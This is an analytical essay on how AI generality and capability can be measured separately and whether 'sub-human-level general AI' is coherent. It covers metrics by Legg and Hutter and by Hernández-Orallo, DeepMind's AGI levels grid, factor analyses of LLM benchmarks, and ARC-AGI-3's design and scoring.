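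The crude learner is far below human level by any ordinary standard. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because its table doesn't record its previous action. A version with a longer memory can solve that problem but fails at another, in which the agent can either rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small immediate reward or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb. Planning one step further ahead fixes this. Each improved version is as general as the one before and performs better, so these agents form a series of general systems of increasing level.

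Nobody knows where humans would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but did not know how they would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as high as a person. The top of the scale is easier to define. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it exactly. Genewein and colleagues still treat this kind of ideal agent as the upper end of machine intelligence.

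Since nobody can compute the score exactly, Legg and Hutter proposed approximating it by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments.

A more basic limitation for sub-human general AI is that the score combines breadth and level in one number. If two environments are equally simple, an agent that collects half the reward in each adds as much to its score as an agent that collects all of it in one and none in the other. A middling score could therefore belong to a mediocre generalist or to a specialist that excels in several areas.

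### Measuring capability and generality separately

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, aimed to separate generality from capability. They noted that people are used to the idea of savants, who are very capable at a few things, and asked whether a system could also be general without being very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do many different tasks, but only simple ones.

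Their method requires a difficulty for every task, which they write as h. The tester works out what share of the tasks at each difficulty the agent solves, ψ(h), and draws the result as a curve. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has a capability of 4. So does an agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 8. Most people would call the first agent more general, because it solves every task up to the highest difficulty it can handle.

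To capture this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate a quantity called spread, S, which is smallest when an agent's successes are packed into the easiest tasks:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. For the agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4, M is 8, so the spread is √(16 − 16) = 0 and generality is infinite. For the agent that solves half of everything up to difficulty 8, M is 16, so the spread is 4 and generality is 0.25. An agent that failed every task up to difficulty 4 but solved every task between 4 and 8 would also have a capability of 4, but its generality would be about 0.18.

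An agent that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and none harder would have infinite generality too, so by this measure a system can be completely general and almost useless. Complete generality also makes a weak system predictable, because if it can solve one task, it can solve every easier one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then measured people, animals and machines. In one test, 496 people solved mazes of varying difficulty. Their capability was almost unrelated to their generality (rescaled to run from −1 to 1), with a correlation of 0.03. About 13% of the participants did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suited only some mazes.

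In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most of the humans. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but failed easy ones that did not. On a set of simple learning problems, though, the learning programs were more general than the humans and had similar capability.

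The researchers reported 13 analyses, whose subjects included mazes, video games, chess tournaments, rats remembering smells and orangutans solving physical problems. Overall, an agent's capability was a poor predictor of its generality. In nine of the analyses, the correlation between the two was between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest correlation, 0.92, came from an object-recognition test with a narrow range of difficulties, and the researchers thought the test's design might have produced it.

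These results support the idea that generality and level are separate, but only for a limited sense of "generality". A program tested only on mazes can be perfectly general across mazes and unable to do anything else. To measure the generality people mean when they discuss AGI, a tester would need one difficulty scale covering mazes, contracts, poems and chemistry. The researchers said a universal measure of difficulty might be possible, but none existed.

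The choice of difficulty scale also matters within a single test. The researchers used two definitions of difficulty to measure 419 programs for identifying iris flowers. More capable programs tended to be less general under one definition (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general under the other (0.11).

### The Levels of AGI grid

The Google DeepMind scale from Morris and colleagues compares machines with people, so it doesn't need a universal measure of difficulty. It is a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top, where "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example systems date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues called their placement approximate.

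| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Human workers on call through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini ("Emerging AGI") |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet ("Competent AGI") |
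| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet ("Expert AGI") |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet ("Exceptional AGI") |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet ("Artificial Superintelligence") |

A system earns a performance level by meeting that level's standard on most tasks, and it can be much better on some. In 2023, for example, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI because they performed at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

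Emerging AGI covers much of what people might mean by sub-human-level general AI. It includes every general system from about the level of an unskilled human to just below that of the median skilled adult. A system at this level could be worse than typical professionals at translation, bookkeeping and programming, and still be at least as good as someone with no training in any of them. The name is slightly confusing because most definitions of AGI would exclude these systems. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI was the best match for many existing definitions.

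The grid's lowest AI row starts at the level of an unskilled human, and the row below it is for things that aren't AI, so there is no cell for a weaker AI system. A program that attempted every kind of task but did most of them worse than an untrained person would be general and plainly AI, but it would not qualify as Emerging AGI. Some of the early language models that wrote muddled paragraphs and got most sums wrong probably fit this description.

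This gap may not have mattered to Morris and colleagues, who wanted to track progress toward AGI and had stronger systems to classify. But anyone who uses the grid to decide whether weak general AI is possible could easily conclude from the missing row that no such system can exist. Adding a row for general systems that perform below an unskilled human would fix the problem without changing the rest of the scale.

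The lower boundary is also vaguer than the others, because the grid gives no percentile for an unskilled human. In a task like reading Portuguese, an unskilled human scores about zero, so almost any attempt is good enough. But nearly every adult has had years of practice at recognising faces or following a conversation, so it's not obvious who would count as unskilled.

### Three machines with the same average

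An invented example shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Imagine ten domains, each with tasks from difficulty 1 to difficulty 10. Humans can solve everything up to difficulty 6 in all ten domains. Three machines each reach an average of 4:

- Machine A reaches 4 in every domain.
- Machine B reaches 10 in four domains and 0 in the other six.
- Machine C reaches 10, 10, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0.

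If generality is the number of domains in which a system reaches a pass mark, the results are as follows:

| System | Domains passed at 2 | Domains passed at 4 | Domains passed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Machine B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine C | 9 | 4 | 2 |

How general each machine is depends on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 4, A is by far the most general, and B and C are equal. At 6, which is the human level, A isn't general at all and B is the most general of the three. At 2, C is almost as general as A.

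A pass mark set at human level has the same drawback as Legg's test for AGI, since A gets the same result as a machine that can do nothing. If this pass mark were the only measure, it would make a small upgrade from 5 to 6 across the board look like a jump from no generality to as much as a person has.

Machine A is below human level in all ten domains, B in six and C in eight. Machine A is the clearest case of sub-human-level general AI. Machine B can do nothing in those six domains, so it is better described as four excellent narrow systems combined. Machine C has the jagged profile common in real AI systems. It can do something in nine of the ten domains, and whether that is wide enough to count as general depends on how much credit a score of 2 deserves.

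In the grid from Morris and colleagues, how the machines are classified depends on the level unskilled humans reach. If unskilled humans reach 2, both A and C meet the standard in most domains and count as Emerging AGI. If they reach 3 or 4, only A does. If they reach 5, none of the machines qualifies, and the grid has no cell for A, even though it can do moderately hard tasks in every domain.

The measure from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues does not need a pass mark. Because each machine solves everything up to its own level in a domain, its spread equals the standard deviation of its ten levels. This is 0 for A, about 3.3 for C and about 4.9 for B, so A is the most general and B the least. The ranking matches the intuitive one, but it depends on a 4 being equally difficult in every domain. This is true by assumption in the example, but for real domains, such as poetry and plumbing regulations,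 somebody would have to decide what makes two tasks equally hard, and a different decision could change the ranking.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

Real systems could be more like A, with every ability at about the same level, or more like C. Comparing many models can show whether those that do well on one test also do well on others. Psychologists have made this comparison in people since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, and a common factor, called g, usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores.

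Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, treated language models like people taking tests. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Companies had not reported 58% of the possible scores. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, scores on all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82.

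He then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among the models. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, had earlier analyzed 591 models on a different set of tests and found that one component accounted for about 66%.

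Some of the 90% arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also analysed shorter periods, within which the trend matters less. The general component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop between the two periods to companies beginning to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or to write code.

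The general component looks solid, since it was much stronger than chance would produce in every group large enough to test. No second factor passed that test in any period. The "fall" in the paper's title is much less certain, because it is based on comparing two groups of seven models and could depend heavily on which models had complete scores. For the period after September 2024, Krakauer had scores for only four models, on a smaller set of four benchmarks. The general component accounted for 64% of the variation in those scores, but he acknowledged that four models were too few for a statistical test.

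Krakauer also argues that the general ability masks specialised ones. After he subtracted the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another.

The average is weak evidence for that conclusion, because subtracting the general component would produce a similar figure anyway. All five benchmarks contributed almost equally to that component, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be low on average, and with five benchmarks of similar variability the average correlation has to be about −0.25. The correlations between individual pairs may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and coding.

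A general factor describes differences between models, so it can be strong even if each model is much better at some things than at others. Suppose one model scores 90% in coding and 30% in science, another scores 60% and 20%, and a third scores 30% and 10%. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation, yet every model scores three times as high in coding as in science. A family of machines with profiles like C's could produce a strong general factor, as long as the better ones were better at everything.

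Krakauer's analysis therefore fits the view that AI ability grows by degrees, with weaker models tending to be weaker on all the tests. On his combined scale, which runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 14, GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, scores 100. No people took the tests for his study, so this scale has no human mark either. It can rank the models but can't show which were below human level.

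## Below which humans does a "sub-human" system fall?

Nobody can say whether a system is below human level until some people have taken the same test. The answer depends on who those people are, which tasks the test contains and what help each side can use, so "sub-human" has no definite meaning unless all three are specified.

### People, tasks and conditions

*The Relativity of AGI* makes this objection to the phrase "human-level intelligence". People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks to compare them on, so the paper treats the phrase as a sociological comparison and not as a definition. It proposes that any claim of general intelligence should have the form

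AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where

- A is the system;
- T is the family of tasks;
- μ is how likely each task is to come up;
- Π is the method of scoring;
- B is the budget, meaning the limits on computing power, memory, examples, time and outside tools.

The choice of μ alone can decide whether a system is sub-human. Suppose an AI system handles 90% of an office's paperwork correctly but only 30% of its customer complaints, while a typical clerk handles 60% of each correctly. The system averages 78% if four-fifths of the work is paperwork, which is above the clerk's 60%, but 42% if four-fifths is complaints, which is below it.

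The paper's criticism of sociological comparisons seems too harsh, though. An exam board's ranking of pupils has a definite meaning because people know who sat the exam and under what rules. A comparison between machines and people can be just as definite if it specifies who was tested and how.

A test's rules can affect scores as much as its tasks do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one OpenAI model on unfamiliar game-like environments whose workings the player has to figure out. The model scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. People's scores depend on similar rules, since someone who can take notes will probably do better at a long game than someone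 who has to remember everything.

### Six comparison groups

Researchers compare machines with anyone from an untrained person to a large group of experts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis requires AGI to have every cognitive ability that humans have.

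| Comparison group | Who uses it | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|
| An unskilled person | Morris and colleagues, for Emerging AGI | Match or somewhat beat someone with no training, on most tasks |
| A typical adult | Legg, for minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues, for AGI | Match such a person's versatility and proficiency |
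| The median skilled worker | Morris and colleagues, for Competent AGI | Reach the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill, on most tasks |
| Every human ability | Hassabis, for AGI; Legg, for full AGI | Cover the whole range of human cognition, including its rarest achievements |
| Large groups of experts | Genewein and colleagues, for ASI | Outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

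How much these standards differ depends on the task. The first four are almost the same for following a conversation, which nearly every adult does well, but they differ widely for organic chemistry, where a system can know very little and still beat a typical adult.

### Typical people and exceptional people

Legg's scale has two human levels, minimal AGI and, above it, full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes full AGI as covering everything that human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. ASI lies beyond that. Legg expects the step from minimal to full AGI to take several years. During that time, a system could be better than most people but worse than the best, so "human-level" and "sub-human" would both be fair descriptions.

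Legg's test, in which people search for a typical human task that the machine fails, has also become more specific since 2023. Teams now search for months, with full access to every detail of the system. When he spoke to Patel, Legg gave memory for specific events as an example of a gap. People can usually remember some of what they heard the day before, and the models of 2023 had nothing quite equivalent.

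Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one, because the searchers may have missed something. Legg accepted this, and said that a system in which people could find no gap would be an AGI for all practical purposes. The months of searching and the full access make it less likely that the searchers would miss an obvious gap.

Hassabis puts AGI at about the point where Legg puts full AGI. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him in February 2026 defining AGI as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can", which he said had always been his definition. He also wanted consistency, and complained that impressive systems sometimes failed at simple maths. As a test, he suggested training a system only on material from 1911 or earlier to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

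The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI gave a different version in October 2026, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the goal is Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity and the equation E = mc². A system with the 1911 cutoff could read those papers but would have to extend them to gravity.

Either version would be good at detecting memorisation, since a system can't repeat a theory that nobody has published yet. Today's language models couldn't take the test because their training data includes relativity, so someone would have to train a new model only on older texts. The test is also a poor match for Hassabis's definition. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, and a machine that worked out general relativity but couldn't follow the plot of a film would pass without having all human cognitive abilities.

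Standards like this can be criticized because hardly any human would meet them, yet they make it easy to say that machines are far from "human level."

The usual defence of a standard above the typical adult is that much of the hope and fear about AGI concerns rare abilities. Most people never make a scientific discovery, so a machine as able as a typical adult might not make one either. The better standard depends on the question. A definition of general intelligence should not exclude nearly everyone who has it, but predicting when machines could run a laboratory without people requires a higher standard than the typical adult.

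The comparison also depends on how much training the person has had. Many people can't play chess but could learn the rules in an afternoon. A reasonable compromise is to compare the system with a median person who has had a month of training in the task. This would measure the system against what ordinary people can learn as well as what they already know.

### Scores from real people

Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, want to replace these imagined humans with people whose performance has been measured. Their framework, released in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several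 of the basic ones. The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say this still needs evidence.

Testers first give the system a wide variety of tasks for each faculty, ideally keeping the questions private so that it can't have seen the answers. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave out people with less schooling because real-world work often requires knowledge from formal education. This probably makes the standard somewhat higher than if the sample represented all adults.

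A system could be below the median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, or at the 99th percentile in all ten. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median in all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten taken together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to correlate, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Under these assumptions, if "human level" meant being above the median in every faculty, about ten out of eleven people in the sample would be below it.

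The ten percentages are therefore more useful than a single pass mark. If passing required scoring above the median in all ten faculties, a system at the 40th percentile in memory and the 95th in everything else would fail, and so would a system at the 5th percentile throughout. Their full profiles would show the difference.

Tools also complicate the comparison with humans. If a system can search the web during a history test, its score reflects how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including any tools that come with it, and to give people the same tools. They admit that a model would then, oddly, seem to become more intelligent whenever its makers improved the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also want testers to measure speed, since a system that needs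 six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that needs a minute.

Their example profiles are hypothetical. When the framework came out, the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition had large gaps. Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build more tests.

A much cheaper approach is to pick a handful of tasks. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a forecasting website, uses four, and describes them all as easy for a typical college-educated human. The system must:

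- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret (in "the jar didn't fit on the shelf because it was too tall", the jar is too tall);
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
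- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all four, and it must be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game. The human standard is also less typical than it sounds, because about three-quarters of students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile and would fail that part of the test.

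Metaculus later changed the question's title to ask about the first "weakly general AI system", so the same four tasks have defined both AGI and something weaker. The question was still open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast from its roughly 1,800 forecasters was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. A separate question about the first "general AI system" had a median of November 2030.

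The question can stay open even though AI systems have become very good at these tasks, because a single system must meet all the criteria under the stated conditions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the criteria, Blockchain News reported. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT papers, so a model trained on it could be far better at maths than the typical student and still not qualify.

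### Are humans general?

These standards all treat people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues think that people are a bad example because human intelligence is specialised. Yampolskiy had argued earlier, in *Human ≠ AGI*, that humans are not general intelligences, so a machine that matched them would not necessarily be one either.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is far worse than the best programs, and writing a program that can beat him is no longer particularly difficult. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive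 their blind spots.

Chess is weak evidence against human generality. Carlsen's inferiority to computers shows a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many kinds of things they can do. If anything, chess is evidence of how widely people can learn, since it played no part in human evolution. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a similar objection from other people in AI and neuroscience, who say that humans can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with calculators. Echolocation, another of Goldfeder and colleagues' examples, supports their case better because bats rely on it and most people can't do it at all.

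Goldfeder and colleagues also argue more formally from the no-free-lunch theorem, which they restate in terms of energy. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy E evenly over n tasks has only E/n for each, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They conclude that nobody could build a machine that does everything computable, and that a machine for any smaller set of tasks, including human tasks, is not truly general.

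Dividing the energy by n is misleading when the tasks have something in common. A child who learns to read can read recipes, contracts and novels, so a hundred reading tasks don't take a hundred times the effort of one. The theorem counts only against claims of unlimited generality.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He accepted that the theorem limits any finite system in practice. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible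 problems.

Hassabis is right that humans can be general without being universal. His argument about what the brain could learn in principle is less convincing, because by that standard the word "general" would no longer distinguish people from laptops. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop could also compute anything computable. So could a clerk with a rulebook and enough paper, who could eventually play chess better than Carlsen by working through a program by hand.

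Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that the limits are real. But every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so that limit can't be what makes a system narrow. The fraction could still include most of the problems people ever face.

In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. They would judge progress by how quickly and reliably a system gains new competence rather than how closely it imitates people, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. Testers could measure learning speed without comparing the system to anyone, but the definition still needs a comparison group because "exceed humans" could mean beating the typical adult or beating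 Carlsen. Someone would also have to decide which tasks are important.

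## Does broad but shallow competence count as general intelligence?

Some AI researchers were trying to build broad but shallow systems long before large language models existed. In the early 1990s, the Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University worked on interactive stories in which a person would explore a small simulated world and meet its characters. Bates, Loyall and Reilly wrote in their short 1991 paper *Broad Agents* that these characters needed "broad, though perhaps shallow, capabilities".

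Bates and colleagues used "broad" to mean that a single character should have goals, react to events, show emotion, speak, remember things and draw simple inferences. Each ability could be as weak as necessary, as long as they all worked together. The characters didn't have to be clever, but they could never seem obviously stupid or unreal. Bates and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to see understanding and emotion in a program until it does something to spoil the illusion, and they thought a character that kept quiet might even seem wise.

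This breadth differs from the generality people mean when they discuss AGI. An Oz character would have had a wide range of human-like faculties, but it could have used them only inside its own story, so it could have been frightened or talkative but couldn't have translated a contract. It also only had to seem broadly competent, whereas language models can actually do many different tasks, though at first they did a lot of them badly. People disagree about whether that is enough for general intelligence.

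### The case that general intelligence is already here

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that it does. They wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, despite many flaws. The models of the time invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. In their view, fixing every flaw, including those that people often have, would mean building a superintelligence, which they considered a separate project.

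In their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig listed five ways in which language models were general. The models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several kinds of input (such as text and images) and dozens of languages, and they could follow instructions for tasks they hadn't been trained to do. Most of the argument depends on this last ability, "instructability". In 2026 Agüera y Arcas still held that the models were general. He argued that generality arrived with language models because training on one task, predicting text, enabled them to do an unlimited range of others.

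The essay compares these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Engineers could program ENIAC with loops and conditions, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Modern computers are vastly faster and more reliable, but ENIAC still counts as general-purpose.

The comparison with ENIAC is a good answer to the claim that a general system must also be powerful, but it is less convincing about mistakes. ENIAC was slow, but a correct program on a working ENIAC eventually gave the right answer. A language model in 2023 could interpret a request for a sum correctly, run exactly as its makers intended and still get the sum wrong, and more time would not always have fixed the error.

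Earlier in 2023, Microsoft researchers had made a more cautious claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, calling GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of AGI. They tried to give it tasks it was unlikely to have seen before, such as explaining how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also listed things it lacked, including long-term memory and the ability to keep learning or make conceptual leaps. GPT-4 is long out of date, but critics still cite some of these gaps when they object to calling newer models AGI.

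Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They argued from the behaviour of language models that the models already have human-level intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, where all four authors work, connects their view to the Turing test. Someone could agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that the models are general and still deny that they have human-level intelligence.

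One objection to arguing from behaviour is that it treats people and language models as black boxes and compares only their outputs. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and the concept of intelligence comes from human minds. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text statistically.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already rejected objections of this kind, which they called "prescriptive" for requiring an intelligent system to work in a particular way. They seem right that knowing how something works doesn't show that it isn't intelligent, since people would be just as intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

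How a system works does affect how much we can infer from a test result, though. A person who passes a law exam can usually answer related questions too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that models are often narrowly tuned to the types of question in the exam, so the same mark is weaker evidence of a model's broader ability. Good performance is much stronger evidence when the situation is unlike anything in the training data.

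### When a broad system is often wrong

Morris and colleagues agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is essential to AGI, but think it has to come with good performance. If a model can attempt mathematics or write code but isn't reliably correct, they don't consider its generality sufficient.

About a week after the essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that people had been making excited predictions about AGI for decades and were still wrong. He had earlier defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. By this definition, a broad but unreliable system doesn't count as even a weak AGI.

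The way a test is marked can make an unreliable system look better or worse. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe an argument by Rylan Schaeffer and two other researchers, who used arithmetic as an example. Suppose that the answer to each question has five digits and that a model's chance of getting each digit right is p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then p⁵:

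| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model seems to go quite suddenly from useless to good at arithmetic if only whole answers earn marks, but it improves steadily if each correct digit earns one. The steady improvement supports the idea that general ability comes in degrees, and that the weaker model already has part of the skill. But an accountant can't do much with a total that has only three of its five digits right. Long tasks have the same problem, since one mistake can spoil everything after it. A system with hundreds of half-reliable skills may therefore be able to finish very few real jobs.

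This is a good reason to deny that the models of 2023 were at human level, but not to call them narrow. A system that gets about 60% of its sums, translations and summaries right is general but performs at a low level, which is what "sub-human-level general AI" means.

### Having skills and acquiring them

Chollet's objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task doesn't by itself show intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The measure covers a range of tasks and accounts for how much they differ from anything the system has encountered.

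Suppose two people with the same starting knowledge learn to play a piano piece equally well, one after a week of practice and the other after three years. They have the same skill, but Chollet would say that the faster learner showed more intelligence. A language model might be like someone who has practised nearly every piece ever written. It could play almost anything on request and still be slow to learn something truly new.

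This seems to have been a fair description of the early models. In 2019 Chollet introduced a set of puzzles, later called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. People take about 30 seconds on average. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning still do badly on these puzzles, however much text they were trained on. Models that reason before they answer began to do well in late 2024.

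Chollet's definition doesn't rule out sub-human general intelligence, though, because efficiency is a matter of degree. For example, a machine might be able to learn any job but need ten times as much practice as a person. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, defines AGI more strictly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The machine would have enough range to meet this definition but would learn too slowly. LeCun and his colleagues also emphasise learning speed in their proposed replacement for AGI.

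The AI researcher Joscha Bach raises a related objection, that a general system should be able to learn from far less data. A child may have heard about a hundred million words by the age of 13, while companies train large models on trillions. The difference is enormous, even though the comparison is a little unfair because the child has also spent those years seeing and touching things and started with a brain shaped by evolution.

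However, the amount of data a system needed to learn doesn't determine what it can do now. That need matters more when data is scarce. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, as in programming. If so, Bach's objection is partly about generality, because a system that needs so many examples might write excellent code but never learn how a particular office handles complaints.

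### Learning after training, and having new ideas

Goertzel thinks a general system should keep learning after its training ends and come up with original ideas. Most language models don't change as people use them, so whatever a model works out in one conversation is gone by the next unless other software saves it.

Some people with severe amnesia are in a similar position. They can't form lasting new memories, but they can reason, hold a conversation and follow unfamiliar rules while they keep them in mind. It would be strange to say that they have no general intelligence. They would find most jobs very difficult, though, because they wouldn't remember what they had learned on previous days. Continued learning therefore seems necessary for human-level performance at most jobs, but not for generality. Voss would probably have disagreed, since he thought a system was general *because* it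 could go on acquiring knowledge and skills.

The demand for original ideas was easier to defend a few years ago. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's organisers pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The organisers regard this as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through an open problem once someone has stated it precisely. They think there is still an "invention gap", meaning that AI is weaker at creating new ideas than at applying known ones.

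A proof that mathematicians had been seeking for over 150 years probably contains some new ideas, whoever first asked the question. Goertzel's objection is stronger if it is about choosing which questions are worth asking, but that standard, like Hassabis's test about relativity, would exclude most people.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests how quickly a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small computer games. Twenty-five are public, and ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't train their models on them.

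Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. On each turn, a player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or, in some games, click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. A player might press a key, notice that a block has moved, find that it can't pass through a wall and discover that the level ends when the block reaches a certain corner. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

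The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from reading would help little. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help either. To limit wins by luck, they ruled out any level, apart from the easy opening ones, that a program pressing keys at random could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people:

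level score = (h / a)²

where

- h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level;
- a is the number of actions the system took to complete it.

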